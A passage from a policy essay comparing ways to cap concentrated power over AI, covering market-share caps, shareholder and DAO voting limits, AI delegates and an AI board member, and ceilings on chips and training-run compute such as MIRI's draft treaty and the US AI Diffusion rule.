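Five companies may still not be enough to keep prices competitive. Suppose the region needs 85 gigawatts on a hot evening and one company owns 18, well within the cap. The others can supply at most 82, so the last 3 have to come from that company, which can charge almost any price for them. In 2007 the commission's staff accused TXU, the state's largest generator, of withholding power in the summer of 2005 to push prices up, and its successor later paid $15 million to settle. Similarly, when every chip is busy, a compute provider with a fifth of the total could have far more power over prices than its market share implies.

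The Texas method of getting below a cap also works better for computing power than for customers, because a data centre, like a power station, keeps working when it changes owners. An operator of shopping agents that had to shed a third of its business would have to transfer customers who chose it, along with their histories and preferences, and many of them might try to come back.

### Mergers and gatekeepers

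Most size-based competition law uses trigger thresholds. American authorities presume that a merger is harmful if the combined firm would have more than 30% of the market and the deal would add more than 100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The 30% figure goes back to 1963, when the Supreme Court blocked a merger between two Philadelphia banks because the combined bank would have had at least that share of the local market.

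A merger of firms with shares of a% and b% adds 2ab points to the index. If an operator with 28% of a market buys one with 3%, its share rises to 31% and the index rises by 168, so the presumption applies. If one with 29% buys one with 1.5%, the index rises by only 87 and the presumption does not apply, although the combined share is also above 30%. The companies can also rebut the presumption, for example by showing that new competitors could easily enter. The test does not cover a firm that grows from 28% to 60% without buying anyone.

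The European Union's Digital Markets Act has thresholds for "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. According to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026), a company normally qualifies if it has had annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. Its service must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. These thresholds don't measure market share, and a gatekeeper may keep growing.

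The Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft as the first gatekeepers in cloud computing, although their cloud services fell below the thresholds. Cloud companies mostly sell through contracts with other businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. The Act lets the Commission investigate a service below the thresholds and consider its market position, how hard it is for customers to switch, and its ties to the company's other products. The Commission opened two such investigations in November 2025 and told both companies in June 2026 that it considered them gatekeepers, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). The European Commission announced its decision on 8 December in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

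The process took almost 13 months, and the companies have six more months to comply. They will have to let users move their data out continuously and in real time, and let them switch between software services offered through the two clouds. A breach can cost them up to 10% of worldwide turnover. These duties address the switching costs that a cap on size would leave in place. But Kirkwood points out that the Act's drafters wrote few of its other provisions with cloud computing in mind, and a third investigation is still examining whether the Act suits the industry.

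A cap like India's would not have restricted any company here. Amazon has around 28% of the global cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%. At those shares, Amazon would have received NPCI's second alert, and Microsoft and Google would have received none. Yet the Commission found that businesses depend heavily on both Amazon and Microsoft, that proprietary technology makes it hard to leave either, and that investment in AI is reinforcing the problem.

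The gatekeeper thresholds could also miss AI agents. An operator that ran a million agents for 5,000 companies would fall short of both user thresholds, because the Act counts people and businesses, not agents. The Commission could still investigate the operator, but any duties would take about a year to come into effect, a long time in a market where the leading models change every few months.

### AI products under a cap

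The rules are easiest to compare when applied to the same case. Suppose an operator has 28% of a market for shopping agents and grows to 45%, either by winning customers or by buying a rival with 17%. The first three rows of the table set every cap at 30%, so that they differ only in the cap's design.

| Type of rule | Operator wins the customers | Operator buys the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on India's model | It must stop taking new customers at 30% | It must stop taking new customers after the purchase |
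| Cap on the deposit model | It may keep growing | The regulator must refuse, unless the rival is failing |
| Cap on the Texas model | It must sell or lease out the excess | It must sell or lease out the excess |
| American merger presumption | It may keep growing | Authorities presume harm, and the operator can rebut this |
| European gatekeeper rules | It may keep growing, with extra duties if designated | The same, and a gatekeeper must notify the Commission of the deal |

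No government appears to have capped an AI product's market share in any of these ways. The European designations cover the cloud services that many AI products run on, but they don't limit anyone's share. The American presumption would apply to a merger of AI companies as it would to any other merger.

India's cap on payment apps is the closest existing rule to a market-share cap on AI agents, though it wasn't designed for them. In October 2025 NPCI, OpenAI and the payments company Razorpay announced a trial in which customers buy goods inside ChatGPT and pay over UPI. NPCI's formula covers future ways of paying, so a purchase made by an AI agent should count towards the market share of the customer's payment app, not the agent's. If one agent came to handle half of India's online shopping and its customers paid through ten different apps, every app could be far below the 30% cap, and NPCI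 would have no reason to send an alert.

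## Voting limits

A firm with 60% of a market makes 60% of the sales, but a shareholder with 60% of the votes wins every ballot that needs a simple majority, even if all the other shareholders vote the other way. A voting cap therefore has to change who can win, and percentages alone aren't enough to tell whether it does.

### How often a vote matters

The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by how often that voter could change the result by switching sides. Suppose three shareholders have 60, 25 and 15 votes. For each shareholder, the other two can vote in four ways: both for, both against, or split in either direction. The largest shareholder decides the result in all four cases. The other two never do, so the shareholder with 25 votes has no more power than someone with no votes.

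A 30% cap counts only 30 of the largest shareholder's votes. The counted votes are then 30, 25 and 15. A majority of those 70 is more than 35, so any two shareholders can form one. Each shareholder decides the result when the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four ways those two can vote. All three therefore have equal power, although the largest still has twice as many counted votes as the smallest.

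That outcome depends on the company's other rules. If a resolution needs more than half of all 100 votes, including those the cap excludes, the two largest shareholders can pass it with their combined 55 votes. Neither can pass it with only the smallest shareholder's support, so the smallest has no power.

Splitting shares between accounts defeats the cap. If the largest shareholder moves half of their shares to a second account, each account has 30 votes, the cap removes none of them, and the same person again decides every outcome.

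A cap also leaves a large holder with much of its power when the other holders are small. Suppose one holder has 30% of the votes and 70 others have 1% each, and the small holders vote independently and at random. The large holder decides more than 99.9% of ballots. A 10% cap removes two thirds of its votes, but it still decides 76% of ballots because the small holders' votes mostly cancel out. The cap affects the small holders more, raising each one's chance of deciding a ballot from about 1 in 7,300 to 1 in 21.

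The assumption that small holders vote independently matters a lot here. If all 70 let copies of one AI agent vote for them, the copies will probably vote together and decide every outcome. The cap would then restrain the large holder, who has no influence, rather than the agent.

### Hamilton's scale

In the 1780s, the Bank of North America gave its shareholders one vote per share. Critics in the Pennsylvania Assembly, which repealed the bank's state charter in 1785, thought the rule dangerous, and one assemblyman predicted "direct tyranny" by the large shareholders over the small (Bodenhorn 2010, *Federal and State Commercial Banking Policy in the Federalist Era and Beyond*). Robert Morris, the bank's founder, replied that voting by property was the only proper method. The bank recovered its charter, but under pressure its shareholders limited the number of votes any one of them could cast.

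Alexander Hamilton designed the voting rules of the Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, as a compromise. Large shareholders had more votes than small ones but fewer votes per share, and no shareholder could have more than 30 votes.

| Shares owned | Votes in one name | Votes if each share is in a different name |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 |
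| 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 200 | 30 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 |

The last column shows how much an owner could gain by splitting. The charter slowed this by counting only shares that the voter had held for three months before an election, according to the National Monetary Commission's *The First and Second Banks of the United States*. A charter in the Maryland State Archives copies the scale but allows 60 votes and requires four months. Most later bank charters also made the first buyers swear that they were buying for themselves, partly to stop a group from hiding its control. None of these rules would have stopped an owner who put shares in the names of loyal relatives and waited out the holding period.

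Versions of the scale had spread from Maine to Georgia by the 1840s. Massachusetts allowed bank shareholders at most ten votes each. Hansmann reports in *The evolution of shareholder voting rights* that about a third of the stock insurance companies that Connecticut chartered by special act through 1856 also restricted large shareholders' votes.

### Small holders or managers

The best evidence of these rules' effects comes from Bodenhorn's *Voting Rights, Share Concentration, and Leverage at Nineteenth-Century US Banks* (2012). He collected ownership records for about 700 banks in 14 states, from the 1810s to the 1860s. Banks with graduated voting had 149 shareholders on average, and the largest owned 10% of the shares, compared with 38 shareholders and a largest holding of 36% at banks with one share, one vote. Some of this gap reflects other differences between the banks, but after controlling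 for each bank's age and capital and the size of its town, Bodenhorn still found that graduated voting was associated with 164% more shareholders and a largest holding about ten percentage points smaller.

States rarely changed their voting rules, and Bodenhorn found no link between the choice of rule and a state's population, politics or bank capital. That makes it more plausible that the rules caused the difference. But ownership may have been less dispersed than it appeared, since an owner who registered shares in five relatives' names would look like five small investors.

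The banks' behaviour suggests that at least part of the dispersal of ownership was real. Banks with more dispersed ownership took less risk of running short of cash or going bankrupt, but more risk on a medium-term measure of default. An owner who had merely spread shares among relatives would have had no reason to run the bank differently.

Small investors had good reason to want protection. When the Canal Bank of Albany failed in 1848, four of its five largest shareholders were directors. The directors had borrowed, or co-signed for, more than half of the money the bank had lent.

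*Shareholder voting rights in early American corporations* (Hilt, 2013), a study of New York companies created up to 1825, also interprets graduated voting as protection for small investors. In related work, Hilt found that publicly traded companies with graduated voting tended to be worth more.

Pargendler and Hansmann (2013), in *A New View of Shareholder Voting in the Nineteenth Century*, doubt this account because it doesn't explain why the rules were common in some industries and rare in others, or why they later disappeared. They argue that many early shareholders were also customers. Merchants who owned part of the local bank wanted loans from it as much as dividends, and a vote limit stopped any one of them from taking control and overcharging the rest. This explanation may suit AI better than the investor explanation, since businesses that depend on a shared agent platform might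 well want votes in it to guard against overcharging.

A voting cap weakens large shareholders, who are best placed to discipline bad managers. Bodenhorn thinks this did little harm at early banks, which typically employed about half a dozen people and left lending decisions to committees of directors. It does more harm in a modern company, where managers run nearly everything. *The One Share - One Vote Debate*, a review of the theory, finds that giving every share one vote is efficient when rival bidders compete for a company. Under a strict 10% cap, a bidder could buy 60% of the shares and still be unable to replace the board.

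In Spain, the construction group ACS and the power company Iberdrola fought publicly over a voting cap. ACS built up a stake of about 20%, but Iberdrola's statutes capped any one shareholder's votes at 10%, and ACS could not get the influence it wanted. Parliament banned such caps at listed companies from 2011, then allowed them again in 2012. Iberdrola's managers could say that the cap protected small shareholders from a buyer who wanted control without paying for the whole company, while ACS could say that it protected the managers' jobs. The cap had the same effect whatever the managers' motive, so evidence on whether caps entrench managers is hard to interpret.

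Other European companies have kept low caps. Nestlé's is 5%, and its statutes count linked companies and people who act together as one holder.

Germany banned voting caps at listed companies in 1998, but Volkswagen kept one under a 1960 law specific to the company. No shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, and major decisions required more than 80%, compared with 75% under ordinary German company law. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20% of the shares, so it could block any major decision, and no private investor could outvote it. Porsche had bought about 31% of the shares by 2007 but could cast only 20% of the votes.

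In October 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled that the cap and the 80% requirement together breached the free movement of capital. They let public authorities keep considerable influence with a smaller investment than ordinary law would have required, and could deter investors from other countries. Germany dropped the cap but kept the 80% requirement, and in 2013 the Court accepted that this complied with its ruling. A cap that applies equally to all shareholders can still favor one whose stake matches it, and a government that set a voting cap for a company in which it had a stake would be suspected of favoring itself.

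### Votes in DAOs

In most DAOs each token carries one vote, but few members vote. *Toward Web 4.0* cites studies in which average participation was 6.3% and the top tenth of voters held 76.2% of the voting power. In Compound and Uniswap, two large financial DAOs, as few as three to five voters could decide most ballots. DAOs that award votes for reputation spread power more widely than those that tie votes to tokens, but their turnout is also low.

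The same review describes a cap on the share of total voting power that AI agents may hold, but finds no DAO that enforces one. DAOs have done a little more to limit delegation. MakerDAO, which issues a digital currency, made its delegation contracts expire after a year so that delegates could not keep using votes whose owners had forgotten about them. The expiry does not limit how many votes a delegate can hold.

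### Lido's vote on its own size

The most informative DAO vote on a size limit concerned Lido, a service that pools ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. People who lock up ether as a deposit ("staking") vote on which blocks of transactions Ethereum accepts, in proportion to their deposits. Blocks become final only with two thirds of the votes, so anyone who controls more than a third can stop blocks from becoming final. In June 2022 Lido had over 31% of the deposits, according to The Block's *Lido DAO begins voting on whether to limit its Ethereum staking dominance*.

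Danny Ryan, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, urged Lido and similar services to limit themselves. Vasiliy Shapovalov, a Lido developer also quoted in Fortune (2022), disagreed. He argued that Lido existed partly to stop centralised exchanges from dominating staking, and turning customers away could well have sent them to those exchanges.

Shapovalov nevertheless wrote the proposal that went to the vote. A yes vote would have committed Lido to slowing new deposits, and a second vote would have decided how. While the ballot was still open, CoinGape reported 99.81% against and 0.19% in favour. According to The Defiant's *Lido Voters Reject Limiting Growth In Key Move For Eth2*, voters who opposed the proposal held more than 99% of the tokens used in the vote.

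This result is very weak evidence about whether a limit was a good idea, because the voters owned Lido's governance tokens, which gain value as Lido grows, while everyone who uses Ethereum shares the risk. It is much better evidence that a party won't limit itself when its owners vote on the limit.

Cardano, another blockchain, limits staking pools through its software, so its members can't vote to exempt individual pools. The software stops paying extra rewards to any pool above a set size, which has been 0.2% of the total stake since late 2020. Large exchanges responded by running dozens of pools each, so the limit restricted the size of each pool but not the total stake one operator could control.

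In June 2025 Lido's token holders approved a different remedy, "dual governance", which lets depositors delay a decision and, if enough of them object, block it until they have had a chance to withdraw their ether. This protects depositors from the token holders, but it doesn't protect Ethereum users who have no money in Lido.

The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* reported 53.6 million tokens in favour and 1.18 tokens against. Lido has issued a billion tokens, so about 5.4% were used to vote. At that turnout, a cap of 3% of all tokens would still let one holder cast 30 million votes, more than half the total, and win alone. To limit any one holder's power, a DAO has to set its cap as a share of the votes cast, a total it can't know until the ballot closes.

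### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting sets no hard limit on how many votes a voter can buy on an issue, but v votes cost v² credits, so each extra vote costs more than the last. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100.

Charging v² for v votes has a mathematical justification. Suppose a proposal is worth u to a voter and each vote raises its chance of passing by p. Buying v votes then brings an expected net gain of upv − v², which is greatest at v = up/2. If p is the same for everyone, someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes, and the side with more at stake in total wins. Lalley and Weyl, in work cited by *Toward Web 4.0*, proved that no other pricing rule achieves this for every distribution of preferences.

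Splitting credits among several identities undermines quadratic voting. One person with 100 credits can buy 10 votes, but four identities with 25 credits each can buy 5 apiece, or 20 in total. If n identities split the 100 credits equally, they can buy 10√n votes, so a hundred identities can buy 100. Quadratic voting therefore depends on the identity checks described earlier.

Some DAOs use a simpler version of quadratic voting that counts the square root of each holder's tokens. Holdings of 60, 25 and 15 then give about 7.7, 5 and 3.9 votes, so any two holders can win, as under the 30% cap. As with the cap, the largest holder can regain sole control by splitting tokens between accounts. Two accounts of 30 tokens have about 11 votes against the other holders' 8.9.

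Quadratic voting is also vulnerable to bribery. One voter pays 10,000 credits for a hundred votes, but a hundred voters with one vote each pay only 100 credits in total, so a briber does best by paying many people a little. *Toward Web 4.0* cites numerical examples in which quadratic voting resists this kind of collusion less well than ordinary token voting. It also cites a model in which the rising price of votes leads better-informed voters to abstain, which would be a poor result for a DAO that had brought in AI agents for their knowledge.

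### AI delegates

An agent that reads proposals for small holders could raise turnout, because reading them is tedious. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025), the largest test so far, ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Uniswap, Aave and Lido. The agent read each proposal and its forum discussion, looked up similar past proposals and how the market had reacted to them, and followed the voting so far. It then chose one option and explained why.

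The agent chose the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with an average of 76.6% for human voters who had taken part in at least five ballots. It still chose the winner 91.7% of the time when it saw only what was available before voting began, so it wasn't simply following the crowd.

The comparison makes the agent look better than it is, though, because most of these ballots were easy to predict. On the average proposal, 94% of the voting power backed the winner. The agent matched the outcome 99.1% of the time on two-option proposals that called for a change to the DAO's software or rules, but 63.7% of the time on those that didn't. An agent that approved nearly everything might have done almost as well overall. On 156 contested proposals, the ones where a delegate's vote matters, the agent matched the result only 54.2% of the time.

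Agreement with the winners also does not show good judgement. When the agent favoured an option in a two-option vote, the DAO's token price rose afterwards in about half of cases, about as often as it did after the voters' actual decisions. GPT-4o mini is old and small by late 2026 standards, so a current model might do better on the hard cases.

On the contested ballots, the agent agreed with 66.8% of individual voters on average, but with only 45.3% of the voting power. It tended to side with the many small holders against the few large ones. If small holders who never vote adopted such an agent, the agent could weaken the largest holders more than a cap would, but it would also become a very large voter itself.

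Delegation can make a group's decisions worse even when the delegate is better informed than anyone who delegates. Suppose 99 members each have a 60% chance of judging a proposal correctly, independently of one another. Their majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all delegate to one agent that is right 80% of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 80%. With a cap of nine votes per delegate, they would need eleven agents. If each agent is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority will be right about 99% of the time.

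Kahng and colleagues proved a general version of this. If voters choose delegates using only what they know about the people around them, no rule can guarantee both that delegation never makes the group's decisions noticeably worse and that it sometimes makes them better. They also found a mechanism that provides this guarantee under mild conditions by capping how many votes any one delegate can collect. Later work cited in *Toward Web 4.0* gives more favorable results for uncapped delegation when people delegate in realistic ways. But in two experiments, people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the groups did worse than if everyone had voted directly.

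For AI delegates, the cap helps only if the agents really differ. Eleven copies of one model that always agreed would be right 80% of the time, the same as a single copy. Agents on different models would fall somewhere between one agent and eleven independent ones, since the nine models that Kohli tested counted as only about two independent judges. A DAO that capped each delegate's votes would probably also have to cap the combined votes of delegates that use the same model.

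Some designs remove human voters. In the last stage of *QOC DAO* (2025), software identifies the groups with a stake in a proposal and creates an agent to represent each one. The agents score the proposal, and the total becomes the DAO's decision without human review. A voting cap would not limit anyone in such a system, because the power lies with whoever chooses the groups and the model.

### Shareholder votes

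Asset managers vote the shares of millions of savers and have long relied on a few advisers to tell them how to vote. In 2020, 114 institutional investors managing more than $5 trillion voted in lockstep with the recommendations of one of the two main advisers, ISS or Glass Lewis, according to a count by the legal scholar Paul Rose. A cap on each investor's votes would not have limited this concentration.

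AI may now reduce the concentrated influence of proxy advisers somewhat. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm replaced outside advisers for its American shareholder votes with its own AI system, Proxy IQ, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, plans to stop issuing a single set of house recommendations in 2027 and to help clients apply their own policies instead.

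But if ten managers build their in-house systems on the same two or three models, their votes may be little more independent than when they shared an adviser. The takeover test from earlier, which is based on who has the power to vote a share, would still count ten separate managers as long as a person at each one made the final decision. It becomes doubtful that a person is making the decision if the portfolio managers approve nearly every recommendation unread.

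### A seat on the board

In September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan, the only shareholder of the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna, elected an AI system called SKAI to the fund's board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent member "with voting rights" that analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. SKAI was to attend its first meeting under a testing regime, according to *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights* (Khodjayev, 2025).

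Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election that year. The fund attributes all members' absences to "objective reasons". It hasn't published how SKAI voted or whether its vote ever changed a decision.

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight board members, including SKAI. If decisions need five votes and the others vote at random, each member decides the result 27% of the time. But the fund's own staff presumably maintain SKAI and choose what it reads. If the chairman of the management board, who is also a director, could steer SKAI's vote, he would control two votes and decide the result 55% of the time. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be a form of splitting that a limit of one vote per director would not prevent.

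SKAI's election may also conflict with Kazakh law. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that the country's company law allows only a natural person to be a director. The fund replied that its special law lets the shareholder elect the board, but Ospanov notes that this law sets no separate rules on who is eligible. He also asks who signs SKAI's ballot when the board votes in writing, as it did at 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025, and whether the ballot counts towards a quorum. Ospanov advises investors to ask for compensation in case a court annuls a decision that SKAI took part in.

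International Holding Company, based in Abu Dhabi, avoided these problems by making its AI system, Aiden Insight, a board observer. The system follows discussions and makes recommendations but has no vote.

### Setting the limit at zero

Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. It would also declare them nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, told News From The States that courts must be able to blame the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

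The bill has made little progress. The Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025 and, as of July 2026, none since. The Alliance for Secure AI testified for the bill, and the technology industry group TechNet testified against it. The bill will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of December 2026, when the session ends.

Much of this ban already exists elsewhere. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, as Kazakhstan does. Such laws establish who is responsible for a decision, which is what Claggett wants. They limit the influence of AI much less, since a human director can still follow an AI system's recommendation in every vote.

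## Ceilings on chips held and on the size of training runs

Ceilings on training runs are meant to limit how capable AI systems become, because a sufficiently powerful model might be dangerous whoever built it. Ceilings on chips limit the hardware available to build and run such a model. A law that keeps AI systems off company boards, by contrast, does not make them less capable.

### Counting the operations in a training run

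Developers measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For a language model, a good estimate of the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens of text in its training. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs

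6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An outsider who knows neither N nor D can instead multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the top speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the run achieves. An Nvidia H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s would finish the example run in about 35 days.

A legal limit needs more precise definitions than these. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the parameters in use and 6 × 10²⁵ for all of them. The lower figure is the better estimate of the arithmetic performed, but a rule has to specify that it counts only the parameters in use, or developers and regulators could disagree by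 a factor of 18. Number formats cause a smaller problem. Epoch AI lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed, so a rule must also specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as a whole one.

### A ban above 10²⁴ operations

The most detailed proposal for a ceiling on training runs is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement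 does not yet exist.

The last column of the table shows how long each run would take on 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at half of top speed.

| Size of run (FLOP) | What the draft requires | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Nothing | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |
| Above 10²³, if it further trains a model older than the treaty | Banned | More than ten weeks |

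Developers already train models well above this ceiling. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 that had exceeded it by mid-2025. The example model above would use 12 times as many operations as the ceiling allows. It would also just cross the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold for extra duties, but would use less than an eighth of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. In a post explaining its choice of limits, MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about a million dollars.

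MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but a developer can measure a model's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous model, so MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and recommends braking hard. It accepts that a ceiling set too low would sacrifice a great deal of value, so its argument depends on the harm from a dangerous model being irreversible. MIRI is an extreme case of Weitzman's planner who prefers a limit for fear of a very bad mistake.

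A developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total operations before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and could check that it used only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model's behaviour looked worrying.

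The technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. An exempt training run could exceed 10²⁴ operations under supervision. These exceptions would preserve some useful research, but they would also give developers a reason to describe a general-purpose model as a medical one. Inspectors would have to judge such claims from the code and data.

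The director could also change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's council, initially the United States and China, approved it. A government that disliked a tighter limit could therefore wait for it to expire.

A ceiling on chips or training runs could not achieve much if only one country imposed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

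### Why a limit on runs needs a limit on clusters

Scher and colleagues compare their ceiling with a 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismometers can estimate the size of an underground explosion from another continent, but no comparable instrument can count the operations in a distant data centre. The draft therefore also restricts chips, since the number of chips determines how fast anyone can perform operations.

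Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. A developer hiding a cluster of exactly 16, running at 40% of its 16-bit speed, could perform

16 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

At that rate, it would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, using the assumptions behind the table above, which are more favourable to a cheat. A cheat would therefore have to keep a run secret for far longer than training normally takes.

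Someone cheating could finish sooner by splitting the training run across several clusters. Under the two-year assumptions, nine hidden clusters could together reach the ceiling in 90 days, with chips worth about $4.5 million. In practice they would take somewhat longer, because ordinary internet connections slow training.

The draft's attribution rule counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the chips are networked to work on a task together. The last test would cover nine clusters in nine cities. The draft also limits a cluster's combined memory, bars owners from moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring, and restricts research into training methods that work across scattered locations.

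These rules help only if inspectors can find the chips. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. MIRI concedes that the 16-chip limit probably can't be monitored reliably.

The draft does not stop anyone from owning a million chips. An owner could keep them in declared facilities and continue running existing models, so the cluster limit only triggers monitoring, while the limit on training runs is an actual cap. However, the council could limit the world's annual production of AI chips, which would slow the growth of the total stock without determining who may own it.

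### Chip allocations by country and company

The United States came close to limiting chip holdings across most of the world. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, which required export licences for advanced AI chips almost everywhere. The rule largely exempted 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany, and kept the existing near-ban on exports to China. It gave most other countries an allocation of chips.

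The rule measured chips by "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 15,824, so the country allocation of 790 million points equalled about 50,000 H100s.

| Who would hold the chips | Limit |
|---|---|
| Buyers in one country outside the allied group, without special approval | About 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027 |
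| A company approved for one such country | About 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027 |
| A company approved to build worldwide | At most 25% of its AI compute outside the United States and the 18 allies, and at most 7% in any one country there |
| The same, if its headquarters are American | Also at most 50% of its AI compute outside the United States |
| A small buyer | About 1,700 H100s a year, outside the country allocation |

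Suppose an American cloud company with worldwide approval had a million H100s. It could keep up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 outside the allied group. It could put no more than 70,000 in any one country outside that group, so it would need at least four such countries to place all 250,000 there.

These percentages restricted where a company could keep its chips, but not how many it could have. A company that doubled its holdings everywhere would still have complied. A smaller competitor with 100,000 chips could have placed only 7,000 in India, so the largest companies would have had the most room to expand abroad. The country allocations did set absolute limits, but small buyers were exempt. Thirty apparently unrelated buyers could together have imported 51,000 H100s a year, more than a country's entire three-year allocation.

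Nvidia objected that the rule would harm American competitiveness. Microsoft warned that countries with limited access to American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission was unhappy that the rule divided the EU's single market, since only ten of the 27 members were among the 18 allies.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced plans to withdraw it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nobody can therefore tell whether the allocations would have dispersed computing power or just moved sales to other suppliers.

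The department promised a replacement and meanwhile issued guidance warning companies about using Huawei's AI chips, about letting American chips be used to train Chinese models, and about allowing chips to be diverted through intermediaries. It then negotiated quantities case by case. In November 2025 it authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A GB300 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so each company's limit was higher than the old rule's basic allocation for a whole country.

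The department reintroduced a percentage limit in January 2026, when it agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Shipments to China could not exceed half the volume of the same product sold to American customers, so this limit also rises with American sales.

Case-by-case approval lets a government respond to each buyer's security record. It also gives officials more discretion than a published limit would, and a country can't plan its data centres around an allocation that depends on the next negotiation.

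### Five per cent of the world's compute

In September 2026 Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, suggested stricter supervision for any company with more than about 5% of American or global AI compute. He compared such companies to banks that regulators watch more closely because of their importance to the financial system, according to 杨, in *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*, a Chinese report on Jensen's interview with The Information. Crossing the 5% threshold would trigger the stricter supervision, but a company could keep growing past it.

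Jensen also said he would accept a ceiling on how much compute a company may hold, and likened it to the position limits in some financial markets. That would be a structural cap, but the report gives no number for it.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at around 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026, so a 5% threshold would be about a million. Which companies exceed it depends on whether the rule counts chips owned or chips used. A rule that counted only chips owned would put the cloud companies under supervision but miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their compute and were each using more than a million H100 equivalents in December 2025.

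Which companies cross the threshold also depends on whether it is a share of American or global compute. If the United States had half of the world's compute, a company with 3% of the global total, all of it in the United States, would have 6% of the American total and cross the threshold.

A hard cap of 5% per owner would require a very large transfer of chips. The five largest owners held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and could keep at most 25% between them. At least 46 percentage points would have to go to other owners, which is about 9 million H100 equivalents based on the world total for May 2026.

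Even this would allow very large training runs. A company with a million H100s, running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, some 3,000 times MIRI's ceiling. A cap on each company's share would spread power among at least 20 owners but would do little to prevent a dangerous model. MIRI's ceiling would do more to prevent one but little to spread power.

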